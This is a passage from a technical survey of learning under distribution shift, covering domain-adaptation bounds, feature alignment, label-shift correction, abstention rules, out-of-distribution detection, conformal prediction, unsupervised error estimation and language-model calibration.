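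That assumption is reasonable for reviews, but it comes from judgement about the subject matter, not from the data. In ordinary learning, a poor set of candidate rules results in high training error, but in adaptation a rule can fit the source perfectly even when no candidate fits both the source and the target.

A few target labels help considerably. Ben-David and colleagues studied learners that minimise $\alpha$ times the target error plus $(1-\alpha)$ times the source error, where the best $\alpha$ rises with the number of target labels. Beyond a certain number, the learner does best to ignore the source data, because they introduce a bias that more source data cannot remove. *A More Unified Theory of Transfer Learning* (2024) shows that a learner can do roughly as well as the better of the two kinds of data allows, without knowing beforehand how well good source rules work on the target.

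Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 published bounds, 22 of which contained a term that no one could estimate without target labels, even under covariate shift. None of the 25 papers calculated its whole bound for an actual problem.

Breitholtz and Johansson then calculated four bounds for neural networks that classified handwritten digits and X-rays, in tests designed to satisfy covariate shift. All four bounds on the error rate exceeded 100%, so they were uninformative. The main cause was the difficulty of proving useful bounds for large networks even without distribution shift, and the terms for distribution shift made the bounds looser still. Some bounds became informative when they used part of the source data to choose a starting point for the network and penalised only its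 later changes. The tightest bound they could estimate used importance weighting, and so again relied on the assumption of covariate shift.

### Which assumptions are enough

The three-term bound holds for a learner that only fits the source data. An algorithm that also uses the unlabelled target inputs might need weaker assumptions. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, tested this for three common assumptions: the divergence between source and target inputs is small, one rule works well in both settings (small $\lambda$), and covariate shift holds.

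| Assumptions | Enough to guarantee success? |
|---|---|
| Small divergence and small $\lambda$ | Yes |
| Small divergence and covariate shift | No |
| Small $\lambda$ and covariate shift | No |

The negative results apply to every algorithm without target labels, however much unlabelled data it has.

The construction behind the second row is like a street with 100 odd-numbered houses on one side and 100 even-numbered houses on the other. A learner knows that none of the odd-numbered houses has gas heating, and it has to predict which even-numbered houses do, using rules of the form "every house below number $t$ has gas". Any stretch of the street contains almost the same share of each side's houses, so the divergence is at most 0.02. Covariate shift also holds, because each house number has one fixed answer.

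Nothing in the data shows whether the even-numbered houses all have gas or all lack it. Whatever the learner predicts, its error rates in these two cases add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them. If all of them have gas, no value of $t$ works for both sides of the street, and $\lambda$ is 1.

The street example is artificial, but it shows a weakness in the covariate shift assumption. When there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input rarely appears in both samples. Almost any pattern of labels is then consistent with covariate shift, so the learner can infer very little from the assumption unless something also connects the labels of different inputs.

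Ben-David and colleagues also constructed a pair of tasks in which reweighting succeeds completely in one and fails completely in the other. Source inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. The target inputs all lie above 0.9. With rules that predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it, the best fit to the source puts the threshold at 0.7 and predicts 0 for every target input. Reweighting concentrates on the source examples above 0.9 and predicts 1 for them all. If the target labels are 1, reweighting reduces the error from 100% to zero, and if they are 0, it does the opposite. The learner sees the same data in both tasks. (The version with target labels of 0 breaks covariate shift, but alternating source and target points, as on the street, repairs this.)

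*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) measures this kind of ambiguity as the uncertainty that remains about the target labels after a learner has seen both samples. It proves that this uncertainty sets a minimum on any learner's error. If the two possibilities for the even-numbered houses are equally likely, one bit of uncertainty remains about each one, the most possible for a yes-or-no question.

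### Overlap and the birthday problem

On the street, no house belongs to both samples. Ben-David and Urner (2012) showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even when overlap is required, adaptation can take an impractical amount of data.

In the proof given in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision* (Urner, 2013), half of all possible inputs have label 1 and half have label 0, and the source covers them all evenly. The target covers only one of these halves, so every target input is half as common in the source as in the target. The learner knows that all the target labels are the same, so a single labelled target example would be enough to determine them.

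Without one, the learner has to find an unlabelled target input that also appears among its labelled source examples. This is the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday, because the number needed grows with the square root of the number of possible days. With $N$ possible inputs, an algorithm that is to have an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, where $\varepsilon + \delta = 1/4$, needs at least

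$$\sqrt{N \ln 2} - 1$$

examples, counting both samples together. That is about 830,000 examples for a million million possible inputs. For black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, it is about $3 \times 10^{38}$.

Real images are more helpful than this, since similar images usually have the same label. Urner proved a version of the result that requires inputs with different labels to be a minimum distance apart. With 20 input variables between 0 and 1 and a minimum distance of one ninth, the learner could still need over 8 billion examples. However, Ben-David and Urner found conditions under which most of the sample can be unlabelled target data and the learner needs no more labelled source examples than in ordinary learning. This is useful because unlabelled data are often cheap.

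### Training features that hide their origin

The 2007 paper by Ben-David and colleagues suggested designing an algorithm to reduce the source error and the divergence together. Ganin and Lempitsky's *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) did this with neural networks, using a method now called adversarial feature alignment.

Their network has three parts. A feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers, a label predictor uses those numbers to classify the image, and a domain classifier uses them to guess whether the image came from the source or the target. The domain classifier learns to guess well, while the feature extractor learns to make it fail. At each step, the extractor's parameters $\theta$ change according to

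$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{label}}}{\partial \theta} - c\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{domain}}}{\partial \theta}\right),$$

where $L_{\text{label}}$ and $L_{\text{domain}}$ are the losses of the two classifiers, $\eta$ is the step size and $c$ sets the importance of hiding the origin. The minus sign before $c$ is the only unusual part. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), a longer account, implements it as a layer that leaves the features alone but reverses the sign of the training signal on its way back to the extractor.

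If the domain classifier can't distinguish source features from target features, the estimated divergence is low. Training therefore reduces two of the three terms in the bound. The table compares the method with training on source data alone and with training on labelled target data.

| Source and target | Source only | With alignment | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits to digits on photo backgrounds | 57.5% | 81.5% | 98.9% |
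| Computer-generated numbers to house numbers | 86.7% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
| House numbers to handwritten digits | 59.2% | 71.1% | 99.5% |
| Computer-generated to real traffic signs | 74.0% | 88.7% | 99.9% |

These gains are large for a method that uses no target labels, and they close between 29% and 66% of the gap to a network trained on the target. When adapting from Amazon's product pictures to webcam photographs, the method reached 67.3% accuracy, compared with 59.4% for the best earlier method. But alignment did not improve accuracy when adapting from handwritten digits to house numbers, the reverse of the third row.

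Ganin and Lempitsky suggested judging success, and choosing settings such as $c$, by checking for low error on the source data and high error from the domain classifier. Both errors can be measured without target labels, and in their experiments this combination usually accompanied good target accuracy.

### Perfect alignment with every prediction wrong

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where both signs are perfect but every target prediction is wrong. The source inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5. The target inputs are uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5. A rule that predicts 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is correct for every source and target input, so $\lambda$ is zero.

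Suppose the feature extractor adds 1 to each source input and subtracts 1 from each target input. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no classifier can tell them apart. But label 1 belongs to the upper half of that range in the source and the lower half in the target, so a rule with no errors on the source is wrong on every target example.

The bound still holds, because the change of features has raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. Alignment reduces the terms that an engineer can measure, but it may increase $\lambda$, which can't be measured without labels for the new data. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites evidence that this also happens in practice. The best joint error was much higher on adversarially aligned features than on those of an ordinary pretrained network.

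Alignment must also cause errors when class frequencies differ between the source and target data. Suppose half of the source mail is spam but only 10% of the target mail is. If the features have the same distribution in both, a filter marks the same share of each as spam. A filter with no source errors therefore marks half of the target mail as spam, so at least 40% of the target mail is wrongly marked. Zhao and colleagues proved a general lower bound on the sum of the source and target errors. The bound is only about 7% in this example, but it also covers imperfect alignment. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls algorithms that align features while minimising source error "fundamentally flawed" when class frequencies differ.

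In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with three sets of digit images, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten rounds of training and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept improving. An engineer without target labels would see the source accuracy improve and miss the decline on the target.

They also proved a bound that replaces $\lambda$ with the difference between the true source and target rules, and *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows how to use a similar term with other divergences. The replacement makes the hidden assumption easier to understand, but estimating the difference still requires target labels.

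### Correcting for new class frequencies

Unlabelled data are much more useful if the engineer can assume label shift, in which only the class frequencies change. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker showed in 2002 how to adjust a trained classifier without retraining it. If $p_0(y)$ and $p^*(y)$ are the old and new frequencies of class $y$, the corrected probability is

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\dfrac{p^*(y)}{p_0(y)}\; p_0(y \mid x)}{\displaystyle\sum_{k} \frac{p^*(k)}{p_0(k)}\; p_0(k \mid x)}.$$

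This is the calculation that turned an 80% chance of spam into 31% when spam fell from half of all mail to a tenth.

The new frequencies are usually unknown, so the method estimates them from the classifier's outputs. It starts with the old frequencies, uses them to correct each new message's probability of being spam, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new estimate of the spam rate, and repeats. Suppose suspicious words appear in 80% of spam and 20% of other mail, and the filter was trained on mail that was half spam. If 26% of the new messages contain such words, the estimated spam rate goes from 50% to 36%, 27% and 22%, and settles at 10%. Only a 10% spam rate would produce 26%, since $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.26$.

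Each round raises the likelihood of the new data or leaves it unchanged. The procedure requires the classifier's original probabilities to be accurate, and it gives a confident wrong answer if the classes change in appearance. If half of the mail is still spam but spammers now use suspicious words in only 50% of their messages, 35% of all messages contain them. The procedure estimates that 25% of the mail is spam.

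### Predicting from causes

Knowing whether the input causes the output or the output causes the input can help researchers decide which assumption to make. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues argued in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) that the process by which a cause produces its effect usually has nothing to do with how often each value of the cause occurs. If the input causes the output, covariate shift is therefore plausible, but more unlabelled inputs shouldn't help a learner find the rule that relates input to output. If the output causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, the distribution of inputs contains information about that rule. Published results on learning from unlabelled data were broadly consistent with this.

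Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, in a paper posted in 2015, used the same idea to find causes. Their method takes data from several settings and tests, for every set of input variables, whether the output depends on them in the same way in each setting. It keeps the variables common to all the sets that pass. These are all true causes, at a chosen confidence level, provided that the settings don't directly alter the output and there are no hidden common causes.

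Suppose the severity of an illness equals a patient's dose of some toxin plus random variation, each with variance 1. A blood test measures severity with an error of variance 0.1. The best linear prediction from the blood test has a mean squared error of about 0.1, compared with 1 for a prediction from the dose. But at a hospital with poor equipment, where the measurement error has variance 10, the same blood test formula has a mean squared error of 9.1, while the prediction from the dose still has an error of 1. If doses also vary between hospitals, the method of Peters and colleagues can identify the dose as the cause. If they don't, the empty set of variables also passes the method's test, so the method reports no causes.

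Predicting only from causes protects against large changes to everything else, but it discards useful information if the changes are small. Nastl and Hardt tested this in 2024 on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. In every task, models that used all the available variables were more accurate in new settings than models that used only causes. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy in the new settings. The shifts in these data were apparently much milder than the change of equipment in the example.

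### Preparing for the worst admissible shift

Liu and Ziebart (2014) kept the covariate shift assumption but treated the unknown part of the rule as an adversary's choice. The adversary picks the labels' probabilities to make the predictor's loss on the target as large as possible, while matching certain averages measured on the source. The best predictor against this adversary has the form

$$\hat{p}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(\frac{p_0(x)}{p^*(x)}\; \theta \cdot \phi(x,y)\right),$$

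where $\phi$ is a list of features and $\theta$ their learned weights. The density ratio is the inverse of an importance weight. Where source data are scarce, the exponent is close to zero and the classes get nearly equal probabilities.

For example, suppose the score gives odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 90%, at an input equally common in both settings. If the input is ten times as common in the target as in the source, the prediction falls to about 55%. If the inputs are normally distributed with variance 1 and their mean shifts from 0 to 3, the same score gives 50.6% at the centre of the new data. Importance weighting would instead fit that region using a handful of heavily weighted examples. The robust predictor avoids confident mistakes, but after a large shift its predictions may be too close to 50% to be of much use.

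*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader family of methods, distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the largest average loss over a chosen set of distributions. One choice of set makes this equivalent to minimising the average loss on the worst fraction of examples, the counterpart of CVaR for returns. As with robust MDPs, the guarantee covers only the shifts that the designer included in the set.

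### How much accuracy was lost in practice

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to tell which of 12 well-known image datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. The datasets were all supposed to represent the visual world, so they should have been hard to tell apart.

They then trained car detectors and classifiers on one dataset and tested them on others. The classifiers' average precision, which measures how well they rank images with cars above images without, was 53.4% on the dataset used for training and 27.5% on the others. Torralba and Efros observed that such a drop could turn the winner of a leading competition into one of its worst entries. Larger datasets still differ from one another. In 2024, Liu and He reported that a modern network could tell three huge web datasets apart with 84.7%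 accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing.

By 2020 researchers had proposed many methods for making models work in new settings, but had tested them inconsistently. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them under equal conditions in DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets. They trained each model on several settings, such as photographs and cartoons, and tested it on another, such as sketches, without using any of that setting's images beforehand. The methods included adversarial alignment, worst-case training and invariant risk minimisation, a 2019 attempt to bring causal invariance to neural networks.

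Ordinary training, done carefully with a modern network, matched the specialised methods, none of which beat it by more than about one percentage point on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also stressed that a method is incomplete without a way to choose its settings. Results chosen using target labels are weak evidence of what a user without labels can achieve.

WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in December 2020, collects datasets with distribution shifts that occur in real applications. In one dataset, a model recognises tumours in tissue images. Its accuracy was 93.2% on images from the hospitals that supplied the training data and 70.3% on images from a new hospital. In another, a model identifies animals photographed by automatic cameras, and it did much worse on photographs from cameras in new places. Existing methods for handling shift mostly failed to improve on ordinary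 training.

DomainBed and the original WILDS didn't give the models unlabelled target data, so they tested a harder problem than the one Ganin and Lempitsky addressed. In 2021 the WILDS team added unlabelled data to eight of the datasets and ran new tests. Adversarial alignment and most other adaptation methods still didn't consistently beat ordinary training.

### Pretraining on almost everything

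The largest improvements have come from training on far more varied data. In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, without using ImageNet's labelled training examples. A conventional network trained on those examples was equally accurate on the photographs, but on sketches of the same kinds of objects it scored 25.2%, compared with 60.2% for CLIP.

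A natural explanation is that the web contains many sketches, so sketches were not new to CLIP. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this in a paper presented in 2025 by training CLIP models on web images filtered to contain only photographs or only drawings and other renditions. They found that much of the models' apparent ability to handle a new style depended on having seen examples of that style.

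In 2025, Teterwak and colleagues similarly concluded that better pretraining had raised scores on the DomainBed benchmark without solving the problem the benchmark was meant to measure. They divided its test images by how well a pretrained model already matched them to their labels. Recent methods did very well on the well-matched images, but every method they tested struggled on the rest.

Language models also learn from very broad data, but Liu and colleagues note that these models still produce inappropriate output under distribution shift, despite substantial work to prevent it. Broad training makes fewer inputs unfamiliar, but a user who doesn't know what the training data contained can't easily tell which inputs are still unfamiliar.

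## Recognising when a prediction should not be trusted

A speech recogniser that does badly on noisy recordings is less dangerous if it can detect which ones it is likely to get wrong and pass them to a person. For more than fifty years, researchers have studied predictors that can decline to answer. But a system usually estimates its own reliability using what it learned from the training distribution, so when the data differ from that distribution, the estimate may fail along with the predictions.

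### The cost of asking

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave the best rule for abstaining, now known as the reject option. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and asking a person costs $c$. If the system gives the most probable label for an input $x$, its expected cost is the probability that this label is wrong. It should therefore answer when

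$$1 - \max_y p(y \mid x) < c$$

and ask when the left-hand side is larger than $c$. With $c = 0.2$, it answers only if some label is more than 80% probable. With two labels and a $c$ above 0.5, it never asks, because the more probable label is wrong at most half the time.

It can be hard to put a number on $c$, for instance when comparing a doctor's time with a missed tumour. A designer can instead limit the error rate on the cases the system answers, or require it to answer a minimum share of cases. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the best strategy has the same form whichever approach is used. The system answers when the chance of error is below some threshold, abstains when it is above, and may have to choose at random when it is exactly equal.

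Suppose 80% of cases have a 2% chance of error and the other 20% have a 30% chance. Answering everything gives an error rate of 7.6%. To answer as many cases as possible while getting at most 5% of those answers wrong, the system should answer all the easy cases and a random 48% of the hard ones. It can do this without exact probabilities if it ranks cases correctly by their chance of error and uses the right threshold.

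Chow's derivation assumes that the system knows the true probabilities, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that this is rarely true. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, Fumera and colleagues showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

Distribution shift can make these errors large. The earlier spam filter gave a message an 80% chance of being spam, when the true figure had fallen to 31% because spam had become rarer. With $c = 0.25$, the filter marks the message as spam because its estimated chance of error is only 20%, but the actual chance is 69%. With correct probabilities, it would have abstained. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that a system can learn when to abstain without estimating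 the probabilities, because it only has to learn which side of the threshold they are on, though it still learns this from the training data.

### Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity from novelty as reasons to abstain. In speech recognition, for example, a recording is ambiguous if it fits two words equally well, and novel if it is unlike anything in the training data. Most classifiers learn only how to separate the classes, which can help detect ambiguity but doesn't measure how common an input is.

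Logistic regression, a standard classifier, can be most confident on inputs far from its training data, where it has the least evidence. Suppose the training inputs lie between −2 and 2, and the fitted log-odds of the positive class are $2x$. The classifier gives the positive class a probability of 88% at $x = 1$, but more than 99.9999% at $x = 10$, far outside the training range.

The one-class support vector machine, which Schölkopf and colleagues introduced in 1999, detects novelty by drawing a boundary around the training inputs, without using labels. It accepts a new input $x$ if

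$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x) \ge \rho,$$

where $k$ measures similarity to the training input $x_i$. A common choice is a Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance. Training finds the weights $\alpha_i$ that minimise $\sum_i\sum_j \alpha_i\alpha_j k(x_i,x_j)$, subject to $\sum_i \alpha_i = 1$ and $0 \le \alpha_i \le 1/(\nu n)$. The user chooses $\nu$, the largest share of training inputs that may fall outside the boundary. With 1,000 recordings and $\nu = 0.05$, at most 50 fall outside and no weight exceeds 0.02. Only inputs on or outside the boundary get any weight.

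Inputs far from the training data have almost no similarity to any training example, so the machine rejects the input that logistic regression classified with high confidence. It can also filter inputs to any existing predictor. However, the user has to choose the kernel's width, often without examples of what the filter should catch. If the kernel is too wide, the filter accepts almost anything, and if it is too narrow, the filter rejects ordinary new inputs.

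Novelty is an imperfect guide to error. A speech recogniser may work well on clean speech from an unfamiliar microphone. And if doctors start to give a different diagnosis for the same chest X-ray, a model trained on the old diagnoses will make errors that a novelty detector misses, because the image is familiar.

### Confident errors of deep networks

Deep neural networks became the leading method for recognising images in 2012, and researchers soon found that the networks could be very confident in wrong answers. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a photograph that would make a network misclassify it. For the network AlexNet, the average change over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1, which is too small to see. They published altered photographs of a school bus and other subjects, all of which AlexNet classified as ostriches.

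Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy reported the networks' confidence the following year, and it was high enough that Chow's rule would have accepted most of the errors. One network labelled a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence and, after an invisible change, as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Another got 89.4% of altered handwritten digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

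Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) started with random images and used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes and keeps the images that a network classifies most confidently. A network trained on handwritten digits gave the resulting images a median confidence of 99.99%, although they looked like static or abstract patterns. A network trained on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object gave a median confidence of 88% to images made with one way of generating patterns.

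They then retrained the networks with an extra class for such images and ran the search again. The median confidence for the photograph network fell from 88% to 12%. But after 15 rounds of retraining, the search still found images that the digit network misclassified with 99.99% confidence.

The results from Nguyen and colleagues show that high confidence doesn't prove that an input resembles the training data. They don't estimate how often a network fails in ordinary use, because the researchers had to search for these images. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a common type of network becomes arbitrarily confident on almost any input when that input is scaled up far enough, much like the logistic regression at $x = 10$.

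In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel set up a standard test for what is now called out-of-distribution detection. A network trained on one dataset also receives images from another, and has to give the unfamiliar ones a lower score. They found that a digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but that confidence was usually somewhat lower on unfamiliar images than familiar ones, so the confidence score worked as a simple baseline.

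Later methods did much better on the same kind of test. In 2017, Liang, Li and Srikant rescaled the network's outputs and slightly altered each input before scoring it. In one comparison, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images accepted fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. But they tuned the method on examples of unfamiliar images, and a user may not know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

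Modelling the inputs directly, as a one-class method does, turned out to be unreliable for images. Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2018 that models trained to give high probability to photographs of animals and vehicles gave even higher probability to pictures of house numbers. Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar data without some restriction on what those data can be.

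### Learners that must be right or say so

The KWIK framework in *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) requires a guarantee of accuracy instead of a confidence score. A learner receives one input at a time and must either predict accurately or answer "I don't know". If it answers "I don't know", it then sees the correct output, possibly with noise. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every prediction must be within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. The number of "I don't know" answers must also stay below a fixed bound.

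The guarantee holds even when an adversary chooses the inputs, so it holds under any change in their distribution. This matters for an agent whose actions determine which inputs it receives next.

One learner keeps a list of every rule that is still possible and predicts only when they all agree. In the original example, a bar has one patron who starts fights and another who prevents them, and the learner has to predict whether a given group will fight. If the patrons are Ann, Bob and Cy, there are six possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker.

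1. Ann and Bob come in. Some pairs imply a fight and others don't, so the learner answers "I don't know". A fight breaks out. Cy must be the peacemaker, and either Ann or Bob is the instigator.
2. All three come in. Both remaining rules imply peace, so the learner correctly predicts no fight, although it still doesn't know who the instigator is.
3. Bob comes in alone. The rules disagree, so the learner again answers "I don't know". Nothing happens, and the instigator must be Ann.

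Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one rule, so with six rules there can be at most five such answers. With ten patrons, there are 90 rules and so at most 89 such answers, whereas memorising the outcome for each group could produce 1,024.

R-max, the exploration algorithm that treats untried actions as excellent, contains a learner of this kind. The learner in effect marks each transition probability as unknown until it has enough observations. Estimating one probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 185 observations by Li and colleagues' formula. R-max uses this signal to decide where to explore, but a cautious agent could use it to decide what to avoid or when to ask a teacher.

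A learner that may answer "I don't know" but must never be wrong needs far too many trials to learn some simple rules. Suppose an alarm has 40 switches in 20 pairs, and sounds only if one particular switch in each pair is on. If every trial turns on exactly one switch per pair, there are over a million combinations and only one sounds the alarm. Each silent trial rules out one combination, so the learner could have to answer "I don't know" about a million times. A learner that may guess "silent" makes only one mistake here, and at most 41 on any rule that requires some set of the 40 switches to be on. Li and colleagues show that, for $n$ switches, the lower bound on "I don't know" answers is proportional to $2^{n/2}$. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) studies learners that may make a few mistakes so that they answer "I don't know" less often.

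The framework also assumes that the true rule is on the learner's list. If the bar had no peacemaker, the learner would still conclude after the fight between Ann and Bob that Cy was one, and would wrongly predict a quiet evening when all three came in. Li and colleagues left open the problem of how to handle cases where the true rule is missing from the list.

### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and it doesn't need a correct list of rules to do so. A large set indicates high uncertainty about the label. Vovk and colleagues developed the method in the 1990s, and Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set it out in a 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*.

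Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, explain how to decide whether a label $y$ belongs in the set. The algorithm adds the new input to the old examples as if $y$ were its label, which makes $n$ examples in all. It then gives each example a score $s_i$ for how odd it looks among the others, and calculates the share of examples that look at least as odd as the new one:

$$p_y = \frac{\text{number of } i \text{ with } s_i \ge s_n}{n}.$$

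The set contains every label for which $p_y$ is greater than $\epsilon$, the permitted probability of error.

In their example, the algorithm has the sepal lengths of 24 irises of two species and must classify a 25th, whose sepals are 6.8 cm long. Each flower's score is its distance to the nearest flower of the same species divided by its distance to the nearest flower of the other. If the new flower were *setosa*, its score would be $1.3/0.1 = 13$. Only one other flower scores as high, so $p = 2/25 = 0.08$. For *versicolor*, $p$ is 0.32. The 92% set therefore contains only *versicolor*, the correct species, and the 95% set contains both.

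At a confidence level of two-thirds, the prediction set is empty, because 6.8 cm is unusual for either species. Shafer and Vovk recommend reporting the largest $p_y$, here 32%, as the prediction's "credibility". A low value is a sign that the input may be novel.

The guarantee requires exchangeable examples, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The score of the new example with its true label is then equally likely to have any rank, so the example is among the oddest 5% at most 5% of the time. This holds for any distribution and any score. *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours* (2014) points out that a bad score makes the sets useless but never misleading.

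However, coverage is an average over all inputs and can hide large differences between them. Suppose a recogniser's sets contain the right word for 95% of clean recordings and 45% of noisy ones. If 10% of recordings are noisy, overall coverage is the promised 90%. If half are noisy in use, exchangeability fails and coverage drops to 70%. A guarantee for each input separately would be better, but *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites proofs that this would require intervals of infinite average length when inputs vary continuously.

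Tibshirani and colleagues restored the average coverage guarantee under covariate shift by giving each score from the old data an importance weight. They tested this on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, with a target coverage of 90%.

| Test data and method | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift, ordinary intervals | 90.2% |
| Shift, ordinary intervals | 82.2% |
| Shift, true weights | 90.8% |
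| Shift, estimated weights | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more from trial to trial with weights, because weighting reduces the effective amount of data.

The weighted method also gives an infinitely long interval when an input is too rare in the old data to support a finite one. It treats the new example's own score as infinite and gives it the weight $w(x)$. With 99 old examples whose weights average 1, a new input with a weight above 11 makes up more than 10% of the total weight, so the 90% interval is infinitely long.

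All of this assumes covariate shift and good weights. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a similar correction for label shift when the ratio of class frequencies is known. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses cases where the new inputs depend on the training data, such as when a model chooses the next experiment.

### Measuring error without labels

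Whether to use a system at all in a new setting depends on its error rate there. Like adaptation, measuring that rate without labels requires some assumption about how inputs and labels are related.

In *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I*, Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian (2010) assumed that the class frequencies are known. If 10% of mail is spam and a filter marks 18% as spam, it must be making mistakes. If it errs equally often on spam and other mail, its error rate $e$ satisfies $0.1(1-e) + 0.9e = 0.18$, so $e$ is 10%.

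With several classifiers, their agreement can take the place of known frequencies. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* shows how this works when the classifiers make independent errors. With two possible labels, classifiers $i$ and $j$ agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their agreement rate $a_{ij}$ therefore satisfies

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (1-2e_i)(1-2e_j).$$

Three classifiers give three equations for three unknown error rates, and the solution for the first is

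$$(1-2e_1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}.$$

Suppose the first and second classifiers agree on 74% of inputs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The right-hand side is $0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$, so $1-2e_1$ is 0.8 and the first classifier's error rate is 10%. The others come out at 20% and 30%. (Taking the positive square root assumes that the classifiers do better than chance.)

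The formula requires the classifiers' errors to be independent. Three copies of a classifier with a 30% error rate always agree, so the formula gives them an error rate of zero. Classifiers trained on the same data often make the same mistakes, especially on unfamiliar inputs, and the estimate can then be too optimistic where it is most needed. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* also proposes methods for dependent errors, and its estimates were within a few percentage points of the true accuracy on two datasets.

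Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, extended the idea to a single model and to measures of error that take its confidence into account. They assumed that each input divides into three parts that are independent once the label is known, and that the model adds up a score from each part. The three parts then take the place of the three classifiers. The new data may be completely different from the training data, and the method does not assume covariate shift.

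Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on images of handwritten digits, darkening pixels in the test images more the farther they were from the centre. The method estimated the model's error accurately from 10,000 unlabelled images at every level of darkening. But they had built each image from three pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each, so that the three parts would be independent given the label, as the method assumes. Real images rarely divide into parts like this, and Steinhardt and Liang call the assumption the most restrictive part of their framework. They could relax it when a label has several known subtypes, such as different ways of writing a 4.

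The method also can't detect that two labels have swapped meanings, since the unlabelled images would look the same. Because it estimates an average, it can warn an engineer that a recogniser is failing in a new setting but can't identify which recordings the recogniser gets wrong.

### Calibration and abstention today

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the confidence of a modern image classifier differed from its accuracy by 16.5 percentage points on average. Dividing its raw scores by a single constant, chosen on held-out data, reduced the gap to about 1 point. But Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that this kind of correction becomes less effective as the data move further from the training distribution. Averaging the predictions of several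 separately trained networks worked better under such shifts.

Language models can be well calibrated before developers train them to be helpful. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice exam questions was 0.7 percentage points before this training and 7.4 points after it.

Knowing when not to answer is harder. In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that included questions with no known answer, missing information or false premises. Training models to reason step by step made them on average 24% worse at abstaining, even in mathematics and science, where this training helps most with answerable questions.

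Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that tests encourage guessing, because most score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. OpenAI illustrated this with two of its models on a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

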